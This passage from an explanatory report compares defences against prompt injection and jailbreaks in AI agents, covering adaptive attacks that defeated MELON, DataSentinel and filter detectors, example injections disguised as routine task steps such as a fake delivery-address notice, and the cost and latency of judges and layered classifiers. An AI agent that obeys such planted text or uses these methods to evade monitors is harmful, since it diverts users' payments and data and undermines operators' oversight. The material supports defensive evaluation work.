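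MELON depends on the attacker not knowing about the masked run. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, because some of the attacker's texts happened to take effect only in the normal run. When the attacker had full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, it deliberately wrote injections that applied only to the user's task, and the success rate rose to 95%. Rotating the neutral requests would not stop an injection that checks for the user's task instead of the decoy.

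DataSentinel was tested differently. The attacker had to make the main model do one classification task in place of another while the detector still repeated its key. The attacking model received a reward for both. Its attempts early in training were crude and failed, but it then found a few that partly worked and rapidly refined them. The final attack redefined the task instead of openly replacing it, and it got past the detector every time. The main model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have without a defence.

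Nasr and colleagues also tested several detectors at once and report that their attacks still got through. They give no success rates for these combinations, so it is unclear how much combining detectors helps, if at all. An attacker who gets a score from each detector can optimise against all of them together, and the detectors' false positives add up whether or not the combination stops the attack.

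### What people found

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. The competitors wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but they produced 69 successful injections against MELON and hundreds against the filters.

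In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people, because hundreds of competitors tried independently and the search ran once per scenario. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A defence that survives an automated search could therefore still fail against a determined person.

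The competition also measured the percentage of attempts that succeeded, as well as whether any attempt eventually did. MELON reduced this rate from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro but made no real difference on GPT-5 at the low reasoning setting, where the rate was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard as a filter. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the rise is probably due to differences in who took part and how often they resubmitted successful texts.

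Nasr and colleagues warn against using their results to rank defences. They followed each original paper's evaluation method, so the benchmarks and attacks differ. Even on AgentDojo, the attacker targeting the filters received detector scores, and the researchers excluded some attacks on Protect AI because the detector had deleted the information those attacks were meant to steal. These exclusions explain how the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini could be higher with Protect AI than without it.

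### A direct comparison

In *METAPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) set out to compare defences. Their toolkit adds prompt injections to existing benchmarks of how well agents work. They used three benchmarks: AppWorld, in which a personal assistant operates consumer apps; VitaBench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer; and Terminal-Bench, in which an agent runs commands on a computer.

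A language model first examines a normal run to find text that an outsider could have written, then chooses a harmful aim. The aim must be something the text's author is not entitled to decide. For example, a shop that changes the customer's delivery address is attacking the agent, but one that raises the price of its own product is not. An attacking model then writes an injection, tests it on the agent and revises it for up to 12 rounds. This produced 183 attacks, of which 104 alter something the agent would do anyway, such as the recipient of a payment, and 79 add a new action.

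The main comparison uses 178 of the attacks. The same inexpensive model, deepseek-v4-flash, served as the agent, the attacker and PromptArmor's guardrail. Each cell gives the attack success rate, the score on harmless tasks, and token use relative to no defence.

| Defence | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% / 82.5% / 1.00× | 45.9% / 96.0% / 1.00× | 44.4% / 82.2% / 1.00× |
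| DataSentinel | 41.7% / 77.1% / 1.04× | 43.5% / 92.5% / 1.06× | 28.9% / 73.3% / 1.05× |
| PromptArmor | 35.4% / 78.0% / 1.19× | 43.5% / 90.5% / 1.11× | 35.6% / 82.2% / 1.17× |
| MELON | 35.4% / 65.1% / 1.67× | 25.9% / 88.5% / 1.66× | 26.7% / 66.7% / 1.73× |
| CaMeL | 0.0% / 33.7% / 2.31× | incompatible | 0.0% / 0.0% / 2.28× |

MELON and PromptArmor tie on AppWorld, and MELON is clearly ahead on VitaBench. However, MELON uses about 40% to 50% more tokens than PromptArmor and completes fewer harmless tasks, trailing by 2 points on VitaBench, 13 on AppWorld and 16 on Terminal-Bench.

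PromptArmor's results are far worse than the near-zero rates that Shi and colleagues reported, but the tests differed in several ways. Here the guardrail ran on a cheaper model, and the attacks included subtle changes to the agent's normal work. The guardrail also received only the text, although Shi and colleagues say that a guardrail can compare a text with the user's task.

CaMeL's result is the most striking but the least informative, because CaMeL is more a different way of building an agent than a check on one. A language model writes a program from the user's request before it sees any outside text. The program then calls the tools, and a second model extracts information from their outputs but can't choose new actions. An injection can therefore corrupt a value that the program uses, but it can't add a step.

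Many of the attacks never reached CaMeL because its program took a different path from the agent the attacker had used to develop them. On AppWorld, at most 20 of 48 attacks reached their target, and zero successes in 20 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Some of these may have failed because CaMeL could read a clean copy of the tool's output instead of the altered one. On Terminal-Bench, no attack reached CaMeL, and it completed no harmless tasks either. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because its design guarantees that most of their attacks would fail, but they note that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

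### How certain the ranking is

The published counts correspond to only 48 attacks on AppWorld, 85 on VitaBench and 45 on Terminal-Bench, so the differences between defenses are uncertain. On AppWorld, MELON and PromptArmor each let through 17 attacks, which is compatible with a true difference of up to 19 percentage points in either direction. On VitaBench, MELON let through 22 and PromptArmor 37. That gap of 18 percentage points is probably real, with a 95% range of about 4 to 32. The gap on Terminal-Bench could easily be due to chance.

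Adding up the three environments gives a clearer comparison.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 178 | Attack success rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 46.6% | 39–54% |
| DataSentinel | 70 | 39.3% | 32–47% |
| PromptArmor | 70 | 39.3% | 32–47% |
| MELON | 51 | 28.7% | 23–36% |

MELON's improvement over no defence is too large to be chance, but PromptArmor and DataSentinel may not have helped. These ranges treat the attacks as independent, although some share a task, and each attack ran only once. But every defence was tested on the same attacks, so comparing results attack by attack could be more precise than comparing totals.

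The tie on AppWorld also depends on which attacks are counted. Under MELON, ten of the 48 attacks never reached the point where the agent would have read them, possibly because MELON had already stopped some runs by mistake. Without those ten, its rate is 44.7%. Under PromptArmor, all 48 reached that point, so its rate stays at 35.4%. However, METAPI's scoring may overstate MELON's rate. For most attacks, it counts a success as soon as the agent requests the harmful call, whether or not the call runs. MELON acts between the request and the call, so the count may include requests that MELON then blocked.

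### Whether the attacker knew the defence

Wang and colleagues describe their evaluation as adaptive. Their toolkit has an option to show the attacking model which defence it faces and what that defence did to each attempt, but they don't say they used it for the main comparison, and their costs suggest they mostly did not. They spent about $65 creating the attacks and another $87 running all the defences on them, which implies that every defence faced the same attacks. In their worked examples, they also rerun a finished injection under each defence.

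If so, the attacks were adapted to the undefended agent but not to the verifiers, and the rates in the table are closer to lower limits. The results for a much simpler defence also suggest this. Repeating the user's task before and after each piece of outside text let through only 41 of the 178 attacks, fewer than MELON, and added 9% to 22% to the token count. But Nasr and colleagues broke a similar defence in 95% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An operator who used METAPI's table to rank defences against adaptive attacks would choose repeating the task over all three detectors, and an attacker who kept searching would soon defeat it.

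The comparison also relies mainly on one model, deepseek-v4-flash. When Wang and colleagues tested other models on AppWorld without a defence, attacks succeeded less often against three of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, but the success rate was still above 20% for every model. Results also depended on the attacking model. GPT-5.6 Luna reached a success rate of only 29% as an attacker because it often refused to write injections, while three other models reached at least 50%.

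### Requests that look like part of the task

The attacks that got through presented the harmful step as a routine part of the user's task, such as a correction to a record or a requirement of the platform, rather than as a command to abandon the task. This shared feature explains why such different verifiers failed.

In one case on VitaBench, a simulated customer asked for noodles to be delivered to the hospital department where they worked. The attacker controlled a merchant's product listing and added a notice that the department had moved. The agent sent the order to the attacker's address, even after the customer questioned it. DataSentinel and MELON missed this attack, but PromptArmor caught it.

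DataSentinel missed the injection because a notice about an address gives its model no reason to stop repeating a key. MELON failed for a more fundamental reason. Its main assumption is that a harmful action doesn't depend on the user's request, but this harmful order depended on both the user's request for noodles and the attacker's address. The masked run left out the request for noodles, so the model had no reason to place an order and the comparison found no match. MELON can detect an action that the attacker adds, but it is poorly suited to detecting a change to an action that the user wants. On Terminal-Bench, it blocked an injected command to copy a system file, which was unrelated to the user's task.

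MELON also misses harm that involves no tool call. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that evaded it, and in 48 of them the agent caused harm through its written reply, for example by recommending an overpriced purchase.

PromptArmor and the small classifiers have to recognise the injected text itself. In another METAPI case, a user asked an agent to delete all the emails they had read, except those marked as important. An unrelated email contained what looked like a technical note on how to tell which emails were important, and the agent deleted two that it should have kept. PromptArmor and MELON both missed the attack. A stricter guardrail might have flagged the note, but it would also flag many genuine notes, since agents read text to learn this kind of information.

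A verifier can avoid this problem only if it checks where a value came from and whether its source had the authority to set it. A hospital address should come from the customer's profile, not from a merchant. DRIFT, another defence in the comparison, partly does this by planning the tool calls and their permitted arguments before the agent reads any outside text. It blocked the noodle attack and let through 31 of the 178 attacks, fewer than any of the detectors did. But it does not check arguments whose values the agent can learn only during the task, so it missed the attack on the emails.

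### What detectors still stop

Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have some value, since they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. The static results support this for only some products. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed template from 30% to zero, while PromptGuard reduced it only to 26% and Model Armor to 28%. PromptGuard and Model Armor therefore offered little protection even against a published attack.

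Defenders can also point out that few attackers work under the conditions of these experiments. Someone who plants a web page usually can't see the detector's score or the agent's reasoning, and may get only a handful of attempts. PIGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 46, which could matter in a service that limits retries. A retry limit matters less when the attacker can practise elsewhere. Protect AI's detector and PromptGuard can be downloaded, so an attacker can run the whole search on a private copy and send the real system only the text that worked.

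## What each check costs in money and time

Providers of language models charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. For one call that reads R tokens and writes W, the cost is

c = aR + bW,

where a is the price of reading a token and b the price of writing one. A check that makes several calls costs the sum of them, so n identical calls cost n(aR + bW).

### One answer and its checks

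Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, reading a 1,000-token prompt and writing a 500-token answer costs $0.002 + $0.005 = $0.007.

A judge reads the prompt, the answer and its own instructions. If the instructions take 300 tokens, the input totals 1,800 tokens and costs $0.0036. A 20-token verdict adds $0.0002, so the check costs $0.0038, or 54% of the cost of the answer. If the judge first reasons for 1,000 tokens, the check costs $0.0138, about twice as much as the answer.

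For an embedding check, the operator pays only for input tokens. OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-small* lists that encoder at $0.02 per million tokens and the larger text-embedding-3-large at $0.13. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini Embedding 2 at $0.20 and the open encoder multilingual-e5-small at $0.015. If the operator has already stored the vectors for comparison, embedding the 500-token answer therefore adds 0.1% to 1.4% to the $0.007 total.

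| Check on one $0.007 answer | Added cost | Share of the answer's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, text-embedding-3-small | $0.00001 | 0.14% |
| Embedding, Gemini Embedding 2 | $0.0001 | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 as judge, verdict only | $0.00019 | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 as judge, reasoning first | $0.00069 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, verdict only | $0.0038 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, reasoning first | $0.0138 | 197% |
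| Four more answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.028 | 400% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 is Anthropic's cheapest current model, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. At these prices, embeddings lose most of their price advantage over a language-model judge. Embedding both the prompt and the answer with Gemini Embedding 2 costs $0.0003 per check, which is more than a verdict from Haiku. However, none of the studies of attacks on judges covers Haiku 5.5, so it may be less robust than a more expensive judge.

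### Why embedding consensus is expensive

An embedding consensus check among five answers costs five times as much as one answer, because the models have to write all five. Embedding the answers with text-embedding-3-small adds only $0.00005 to a bill of $0.035. The total is more than the cost of a reasoning judge. Comparing the ten pairs of vectors takes far less than a millisecond.

In general, a panel of K members costs

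c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K + K·e·W,

where each c is one member's cost and e is the encoder's price per token. The bill grows in proportion to K, although a small panel drawn at random is more likely to have a malicious majority.

An operator can reduce this cost by storing the model's work on the prompt and reusing it for each answer, but only if all five answers come from the same model. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal reading price to store a prompt for five minutes and one twentieth of that reading price for each reuse on Sonnet 5.5. If a prompt this short qualifies, five answers would still cost about four times as much as one, because most of the cost is for writing the answers. Anthropic also halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait, but a verifier usually has to decide before a tool call runs.

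Shorter outputs save more. Five members that each write only a 20-token answer, without reasoning first, cost $0.011, about 1.6 times as much as the original answer. Hidden reasoning would remove this saving, since providers such as Google Cloud charge for it at the same rate as written output. Panel members can also vote on one finished answer instead of each writing their own. Five short verdicts cost $0.019 from Sonnet 5.5 and less than $0.001 from Haiku. The jury cascade saves calls by stopping when its first two models agree.

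These percentages depend on the relative lengths of the texts in the example. Agents read long tool outputs and write short calls, so a check that reads only the latest output adds relatively little. In METAPI's tests, PromptArmor added less than 20% to token use, while MELON added about 70%. The percentages also change with prices. A verdict from Gemini 3.8 Flash costs 20% as much as the example answer at Google's introductory price and will cost 41% as much from January 2027, when that price doubles.

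### Adding up the time

A language model works in two phases. It first reads the whole prompt, processing many tokens at once, and then writes its output one token at a time. One call therefore takes roughly

t = h + R/u + W/w,

where h is the fixed delay from the network and queue, u the reading speed and w the much lower writing speed, both in tokens per second.

The times of steps that follow one another add up. When steps run at the same time, only the slowest counts. For a judge, the total is

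T = t(answer) + t(judge),

and for a panel whose members answer in parallel it is

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, t_K) + t(comparison).

Suppose a model has a fixed delay of 0.3 seconds, reads 5,000 tokens per second and writes 100 per second. The example answer then takes 5.5 seconds. A judge that writes only a verdict adds about 0.9 seconds, and a judge that reasons first adds 10.9, which triples the total wait. Five panel members answering in parallel still take about 5.5 seconds if none is slow, so a panel mostly adds expense, while a reasoning judge adds both expense and delay.

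If a chatbot checks its complete answer before showing it, the added wait is longer than these figures. The user has to wait for the model to finish the answer and the verifier to accept it, instead of starting to read after about half a second while the model writes the rest. For an agent, the delay recurs at every checked call, so a judge that takes two seconds adds 40 seconds to a task with 20 checked calls.

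*ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) reduces the judge's delay by skipping the writing phase. It gives a small classifier the internal activations that a guardrail model has computed by the end of the reading phase. In tests on four guardrail models, this made detection more accurate and several times faster. However, an attacker with access to the weights can target such a classifier, as the earlier test on Qwen3-4B showed.

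### Waiting for the slowest member

A panel that needs every vote has to wait for its slowest member. If each of five members independently replies within ten seconds 95% of the time, the panel will take longer than ten seconds in about 23% of cases.

A majority vote can stop as soon as three members agree. At least three of the five reply within ten seconds 99.9% of the time, so this rule avoids most of the delay when the early votes match. It also limits what a Byzantine member can do by staying silent. If the panel requires unanimity, one silent member can block every decision until a timeout, and the operator must then either reject a possibly good output or accept one the full panel never approved.

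### Measured speeds of guardrail models and judges

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) compares fast classifiers with full language-model judges on the same prompts. The researchers work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They used 770 harmless prompts from public-service chatbots, some chosen because they resemble attacks, and 159 attacks that GPT-4o refined against such chatbots. The judges had to classify the user's intent, assess the possible harm and criticise their own first verdict before giving a final one.

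The false positive rates in this table follow from the published precision and recall.

| Verifier | Type | Latency | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Small classifier | 0.04 s | 15.7% | 4.8% |
| Protect AI | Small classifier | 0.04 s | 39.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Guardrail language model | 0.53 s | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | Guardrail language model | 1.00 s | 54.1% | 9.6% |
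| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Prompted judge | 1.44 s | 81.1% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Prompted judge | 1.52 s | 86.8% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted judge | 1.85 s | 89.9% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Prompted judge | 2.02 s | 91.8% | 4.8% |

The small classifiers were about 40 times faster than the judges but missed most attacks. GovTech uses Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite in its live guardrail service. The attacks targeted the chatbots, so none of these results show how the verifiers perform against attacks adapted to them. Le and colleagues also tested Amazon's commercial filter. The published figures imply that it flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts but only 59 of the 159 attacks, which looks more like swapped labels than a real result.

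They then ran several judges in parallel and combined their scores with adjustable weights. Some pairs did slightly better than a single judge, but adding more models often made detection worse. Parallel judges add little delay, but the operator pays for each one, in this case for little or no improvement in detection.

Latencies from different studies are hard to compare. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took one second in GovTech's test, while the 8-billion-parameter version took 0.15 seconds in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of fifteen guardrail models. The larger model can only have been faster because the hardware and serving software differed. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* states that its latencies are useful as ratios within one run, not as absolute values.

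Claims of large speed-ups have the same problem. *GuardNet* (2026) presents a set of small neural networks that together take about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, roughly 400 times faster than language-model judges on the same hardware. At that ratio, the judges, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, would take about 20 seconds per verdict, but operators would normally run them on graphics processors. The judges were also more accurate than the small networks.

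An even simpler classifier, a linear one, averaged 0.32 milliseconds on 524 test cases in *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), against 49 milliseconds for the smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Meta's model missed 138 attacks, more than half of the total, and its slowest 5% of checks took at least 324 milliseconds. The linear classifier caught many more attacks, but a larger share of its alarms were false. Neither average would be noticeable beside the one or two seconds a judge takes, so below about 50 milliseconds, accuracy matters much more than further speed.

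### Reflex-Guard

Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) measured the speed and accuracy of *Reflex-Guard*, a complete embedding check that screens users' prompts for harmful requests. A check on outputs would involve the same steps. The software first looks for disguised text and decodes any Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. A public encoder with 33 million parameters, bge-small-en-v1.5, then turns the prompt into a vector with 384 components. Finally, a classifier estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful, and the software blocks the prompt if that probability is at least 0.25.

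The researchers compared seven classifiers, most of which combine many small decision trees. They timed 100 prompts, one at a time, on a Tesla T4, a modest graphics processor available through Google Colab.

| Classifier | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC | Mean time | Median time | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 0.984 | 53 ms | 41 ms | 326 ms |
| LightGBM | 95.8% | 0.990 | 55 ms | 42 ms | 285 ms |
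| HistGradientBoosting | 95.9% | 0.990 | 70 ms | 53 ms | 464 ms |
| XGBoost | 94.3% | 0.985 | 86 ms | 66 ms | 541 ms |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.0% | 0.969 | 89 ms | 72 ms | 492 ms |
| AdaBoost | 92.5% | 0.977 | 117 ms | 100 ms | 355 ms |
| Random forest | 95.2% | 0.984 | 194 ms | 182 ms | 423 ms |

The encoder takes about 35 milliseconds whichever classifier follows it, so a faster classifier can save little time. The paper's headline combines 95.9% detection with a latency of 37.6 milliseconds, but these figures come from different classifiers. HistGradientBoosting achieved the 95.9%, with a mean time of 70 milliseconds. The 37.6 milliseconds is the encoder's time plus LightGBM's, without the overhead of a real request. Elsewhere, the paper gives 53 milliseconds for HistGradientBoosting and 65 for LightGBM, which makes LightGBM the slower of the two.

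Ahmed and colleagues compare these times with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a guardrail model from Meta. They took that number from earlier work instead of measuring it on the same hardware. They also rank the systems by an efficiency score,

100 × detection rate / log₂(latency in milliseconds + 1),

which leaves out false positives. A program that rejected every prompt in one millisecond would score 100, while the best version of Reflex-Guard scores 16.8.

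The detection rates are also less certain than they look. The paper describes a test set of 2,568 harmful prompts, all from sources the classifiers never saw in training, and 2,000 harmless ones, which would make the set 56% harmful. But the published accuracy, precision and detection rates are consistent with one another only if about 51% of the test prompts were harmful, the same share as in the full dataset. The results may therefore come from a random split, with prompts from the same sources in both training and testing. All the harmless prompts also come from a single collection, so a classifier could succeed partly by recognising that collection's style.

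Ahmed and colleagues then tested HistGradientBoosting on three families of attack. GCG adds a suffix found with gradients, Base64 hides the request in an encoding, and DrAttack splits the request into parts and places them in a harmless-looking context.

| Attack | Samples | Detected at threshold 0.25 | Detected at threshold 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Base64 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
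| DrAttack | 60 | 0% | 100% |

Without the decoding step, the check detected only 7% of the Base64 prompts, so the result depends on recognising the encoding in advance. The check failed completely on DrAttack, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that surrounding a payload with harmless material can keep the vector in the region the check accepts.

The paper recommends the lower threshold for prompts that resemble DrAttack, and reports that it causes no false positives because no harmless prompt scored above 0.027. This contradicts the main results, where the same classifier's precision at the higher threshold of 0.25 implies that it flagged about 5% of harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce that share. An operator would need to repeat the test before relying on its result.

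None of the three attacks was adaptive, because their designers aimed them at language models, not at this encoder or its classifiers. Ahmed and colleagues state that they did not test attackers who know either component. The encoder is public, and Liang and colleagues took only seconds to find suffixes that moved the vectors of another small encoder. Reflex-Guard is therefore good evidence that an embedding check can run in well under a tenth of a second on cheap hardware, but it does not measure how secure the check is against an attacker who targets it.

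### The price of a false alarm

Token prices don't include the cost of having people review false alarms. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends one minute on each alarm, each review costs $0.50. When nearly all outputs are harmless, a false positive rate of α adds $0.50 × α to the average cost of an output. At 5%, this is $0.025, more than three times the cost of the example answer and 2,500 times the cost of embedding it with text-embedding-3-small. At 0.4%, the rate for the full sequence in Claude Code's auto mode, it is $0.002.

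On these assumptions, a better verifier can easily pay for itself. The Sonnet judge costs $0.0038 per answer, so it saves money if it lowers the false positive rate by more than 0.76 percentage points. In GovTech's test, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had a false positive rate 13 points lower than Protect AI's classifier, a difference that would save almost seven cents per prompt in reviews. The difference would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, which contains fewer harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

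Small tests cannot show whether a false-alarm rate is low enough. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested fast decision models as filters for prompt injection, and only one of them raised a false alarm on 50 difficult harmless prompts. But even a filter that raises no false alarms in 50 prompts could still have a true rate of almost 6%. At that rate, reviewing the false alarms at $0.50 each would cost about four times as much as the answers.

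An operator can avoid paying reviewers by having the software block the output or try again. A retry costs little more than generating another answer. But a verifier that gives repeatable results may reject the same harmless answer again, and a user whose task fails also loses time or money.

### Setting thresholds again

A threshold works only with the model whose scores were used to set it. Liang and colleagues found that encoders differ widely in how similar they rate unrelated texts, so a cutoff of 0.7 could be strict on one encoder and accept almost everything on another. A judge's scores can also shift when its provider updates the model, so its threshold needs rechecking after each update. A panel of five models, each updated twice a year, would need ten such checks a year.

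An operator needs roughly 9,500 harmless outputs to measure a false positive rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points. Running the Sonnet judge on all of them costs $36, or $18 at the batch price, which is an option because calibration doesn't need immediate results. Running an embedding check on all of them costs about ten cents. Having people confirm that every output is harmless would cost $4,750 at $0.50 each. If attacks are much rarer than 1 in 100, the operator can treat ordinary traffic as harmless and have people review only the alarms. The operator still needs attacks to measure the detection rate, and an adaptive test needs new ones each time the verifier changes.

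### What an attack costs the attacker

A verifier may still be useful if it makes attacks too expensive. Attack studies usually report the number of attempts rather than the cost, but METAPI's figures allow an estimate. Creating its attacks cost about $65, and 83 of them succeeded against an undefended agent, so each success cost roughly 80 cents. The attacks were created with an inexpensive model and did not have to get past a verifier.

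For an attacker who does face one, the cost of failed searches matters too. If each attempt costs k, a successful search takes m attempts on average, a share q of searches succeed, and the attacker abandons the others after N attempts, then

cost per success = k [m + N(1 − q)/q].

In Nasr and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, every search against the undefended agent succeeded, with a median of 13 attempts. Against PIGuard, 71% of searches succeeded, with a median of 46 attempts and a limit of 800. If each attempt costs two cents and the medians are close to the averages, a success costs $0.26 without a defence and about $7.50 against PIGuard. Most of the increase comes from searches that fail after 800 attempts, so an attacker who gave up sooner and moved on to another target could pay less.

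Even $7.50 is little compared with the value of a stolen password or a diverted payment. An attacker can also reuse a successful text on every agent that reads the same page, which lowers the cost per victim. The operator pays to check every output, whether or not anyone attacks. A verifier raises the attacker's costs more when each failed attempt has a consequence, such as a closed account or a call to a human reviewer.

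## Cheap checks placed before or beside a language-model judge

An operator who cannot afford to run a judge on every output can put a cheaper check in front of it, such as a set of rules, an embedding check or a small classifier. The effect on security depends on whether the cheaper check can accept an output by itself. If it can, the judge reads only the outputs that the check flags as suspicious. If it can only reject outputs or send them to a person, nothing passes without the judge's approval.

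### The arithmetic of two checks

Let p₁ be the share of attacks that the cheap check misses, p₂ the share that the judge misses, and m the share that both miss. If both must approve, an attack gets through only when both miss it, so the miss rate is m. If the cheap check may clear outputs, an attack also gets through when the cheap check flags it and the judge then accepts it. The miss rate is therefore

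p₁ + p₂ − m.

Suppose the cheap check misses 20% of attacks and the judge misses 10%. If their errors are independent, m, the share of attacks that both miss, is 2%. If the cheap check misses every attack that the judge misses, m is 10%. The table also includes false positives, assuming the cheap check wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs and the judge wrongly flags 2%.

| Arrangement | Attacks missed, independent errors | Attacks missed, possible range | Harmless outputs rejected, independent errors | Harmless outputs the judge reads |
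|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 10% | 10% | 2% | 100% |
| Both must approve | 2% | 0–10% | 6.9% | 95% |
| Cheap check may clear | 28% | 20–30% | 0.1% | 5% |

Requiring both the cheap check and the judge to approve an output can lower the miss rate, but it saves almost no money because the judge still reads nearly all the harmless traffic. False positives also add up, because either check can reject a harmless output. Letting the cheap check clear outputs without the judge reduces the judge's workload and the false positives, but misses more attacks than the judge would alone. Claude Code's auto mode showed a similar tradeoff, with its two stages together producing fewer false positives but more misses than the first stage alone.

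A clearing check is safer if it flags more outputs for the judge. If it missed only 1% of attacks, the whole system would miss 10% to 11%, about the same as the judge alone. The average cost per output is c₁ + s·c₂, where c₁ is the cost of the clearing check, c₂ is the cost of the judge, and s is the share of outputs that go on to the judge. The reasoning judge from the earlier example costs $0.0138 per answer, so if s is 5.5%, it adds less than a tenth of a cent per output.

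Embedding checks often cannot catch most false answers and still save money. In Sinha's two hardest tests, a threshold that caught most false answers also flagged nearly all the faithful ones, so the judge would have had to check almost every answer.

### What an adaptive attacker changes

The 20% and 10% in the example are averages over one set of attacks, and an attacker can change both figures. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. One of them, a filter that flags improbable text, blocked all 100 prompts with a fixed adversarial suffix but none of the 100 that a search had optimised against the filter. If such a filter could clear outputs on its own, all 100 optimised prompts would get through without reaching the judge. Requiring the judge's approval as well would preserve the protection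 the judge provides.

An attacker who optimises against both checks keeps only the attacks that both miss. At a joint miss rate of 2%, 50 independent drafts have a 64% chance of including at least one success, and 100 drafts have an 87% chance. The search is faster if the attacker can tell which check rejected a draft. Getting past the first check then takes five attempts on average and getting past the second takes ten, for a total of 15 instead of 50, provided that changing a draft to pass one check does not make it fail the other.

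McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, found a similar weakness in a pipeline of two classifiers. The pipeline stopped three ordinary attacks completely but let through 71% of attacks that targeted it in stages. An operator can return the same refusal whichever check rejects an input, but response times may still reveal which one did, because a judge takes much longer than a filter.

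Alotaibi and Ahmed's full results show that a long stack of safeguards can add little protection. Without a safeguard, their optimised attacks succeeded 74% of the time. A guardrail model with 8 billion parameters cut this to 3%. Of the other six safeguards, the best cut it to 65%, and the rest made no measurable difference. The guardrail model let through 19% of a second kind of attack, in which a model rewrites its own prompts, although that attack had only a thirtieth of the search budget.

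The stack also refused more harmless test prompts than separate tests had suggested, 83% instead of the 60% predicted by combining the individual false-refusal rates. Estimates of combined miss rates based on individual ones were likewise too low in every comparison precise enough to tell. An operator therefore needs to attack and measure the assembled system.

### How often two checks miss the same attack

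For two checks that read the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the joint miss rate as

m = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. In the running example this is 2% + 12% × ρ.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this correlation on 560 agent actions that a verifier should block. The verifiers were a program with 174 text-matching rules and four language-model judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% of the actions got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence.

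If an escalation to a person counts as a miss, the median correlation between misses was 0.43 for two judges and 0.01 for the rules and a judge. In the running example, these correlations would give joint miss rates of 7.2% for two judges and 2.2% for the rules and a judge. A weak check of a different kind can therefore be more useful than another good judge. Across four panels of three judges, the rules caught 86 actions that a panel had missed, while a fourth judge caught 22.

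Making the cheap check more accurate doesn't necessarily help the system. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the program's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that the three-judge panels had missed, because the new rules covered actions that were already easy for the judges.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the rules work, because their developers had tuned them on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after failures on another. On the third, the rules missed 52.9%. Yang detected no dependence between the rules and the judges, but had too little data to establish independence. The test also included no adaptive attacker. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

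### Anthropic's light first stage

Anthropic uses a clearing check to stop its models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed it.

The previous generation of classifiers checked prompts and answers separately. Attackers got past them by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or having the model answer in code words. Their replacement, an "exchange classifier", is a language model trained to read each answer together with its prompt. This made the code words easier to recognise but increased the computation needed for the check by half.

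They then put a classifier about a third of the size in front of a newer exchange classifier. The smaller classifier cleared about 90% of traffic and sent the rest to the larger one. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4. The newer exchange classifier alone accounted for a factor of 3, so adding the first stage contributed a factor of about 1.8.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations. The main model has already computed these, so the probe costs almost nothing. It clears about 94.5% of traffic by itself. For the other 5.5%, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the software combines the two scores:

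final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

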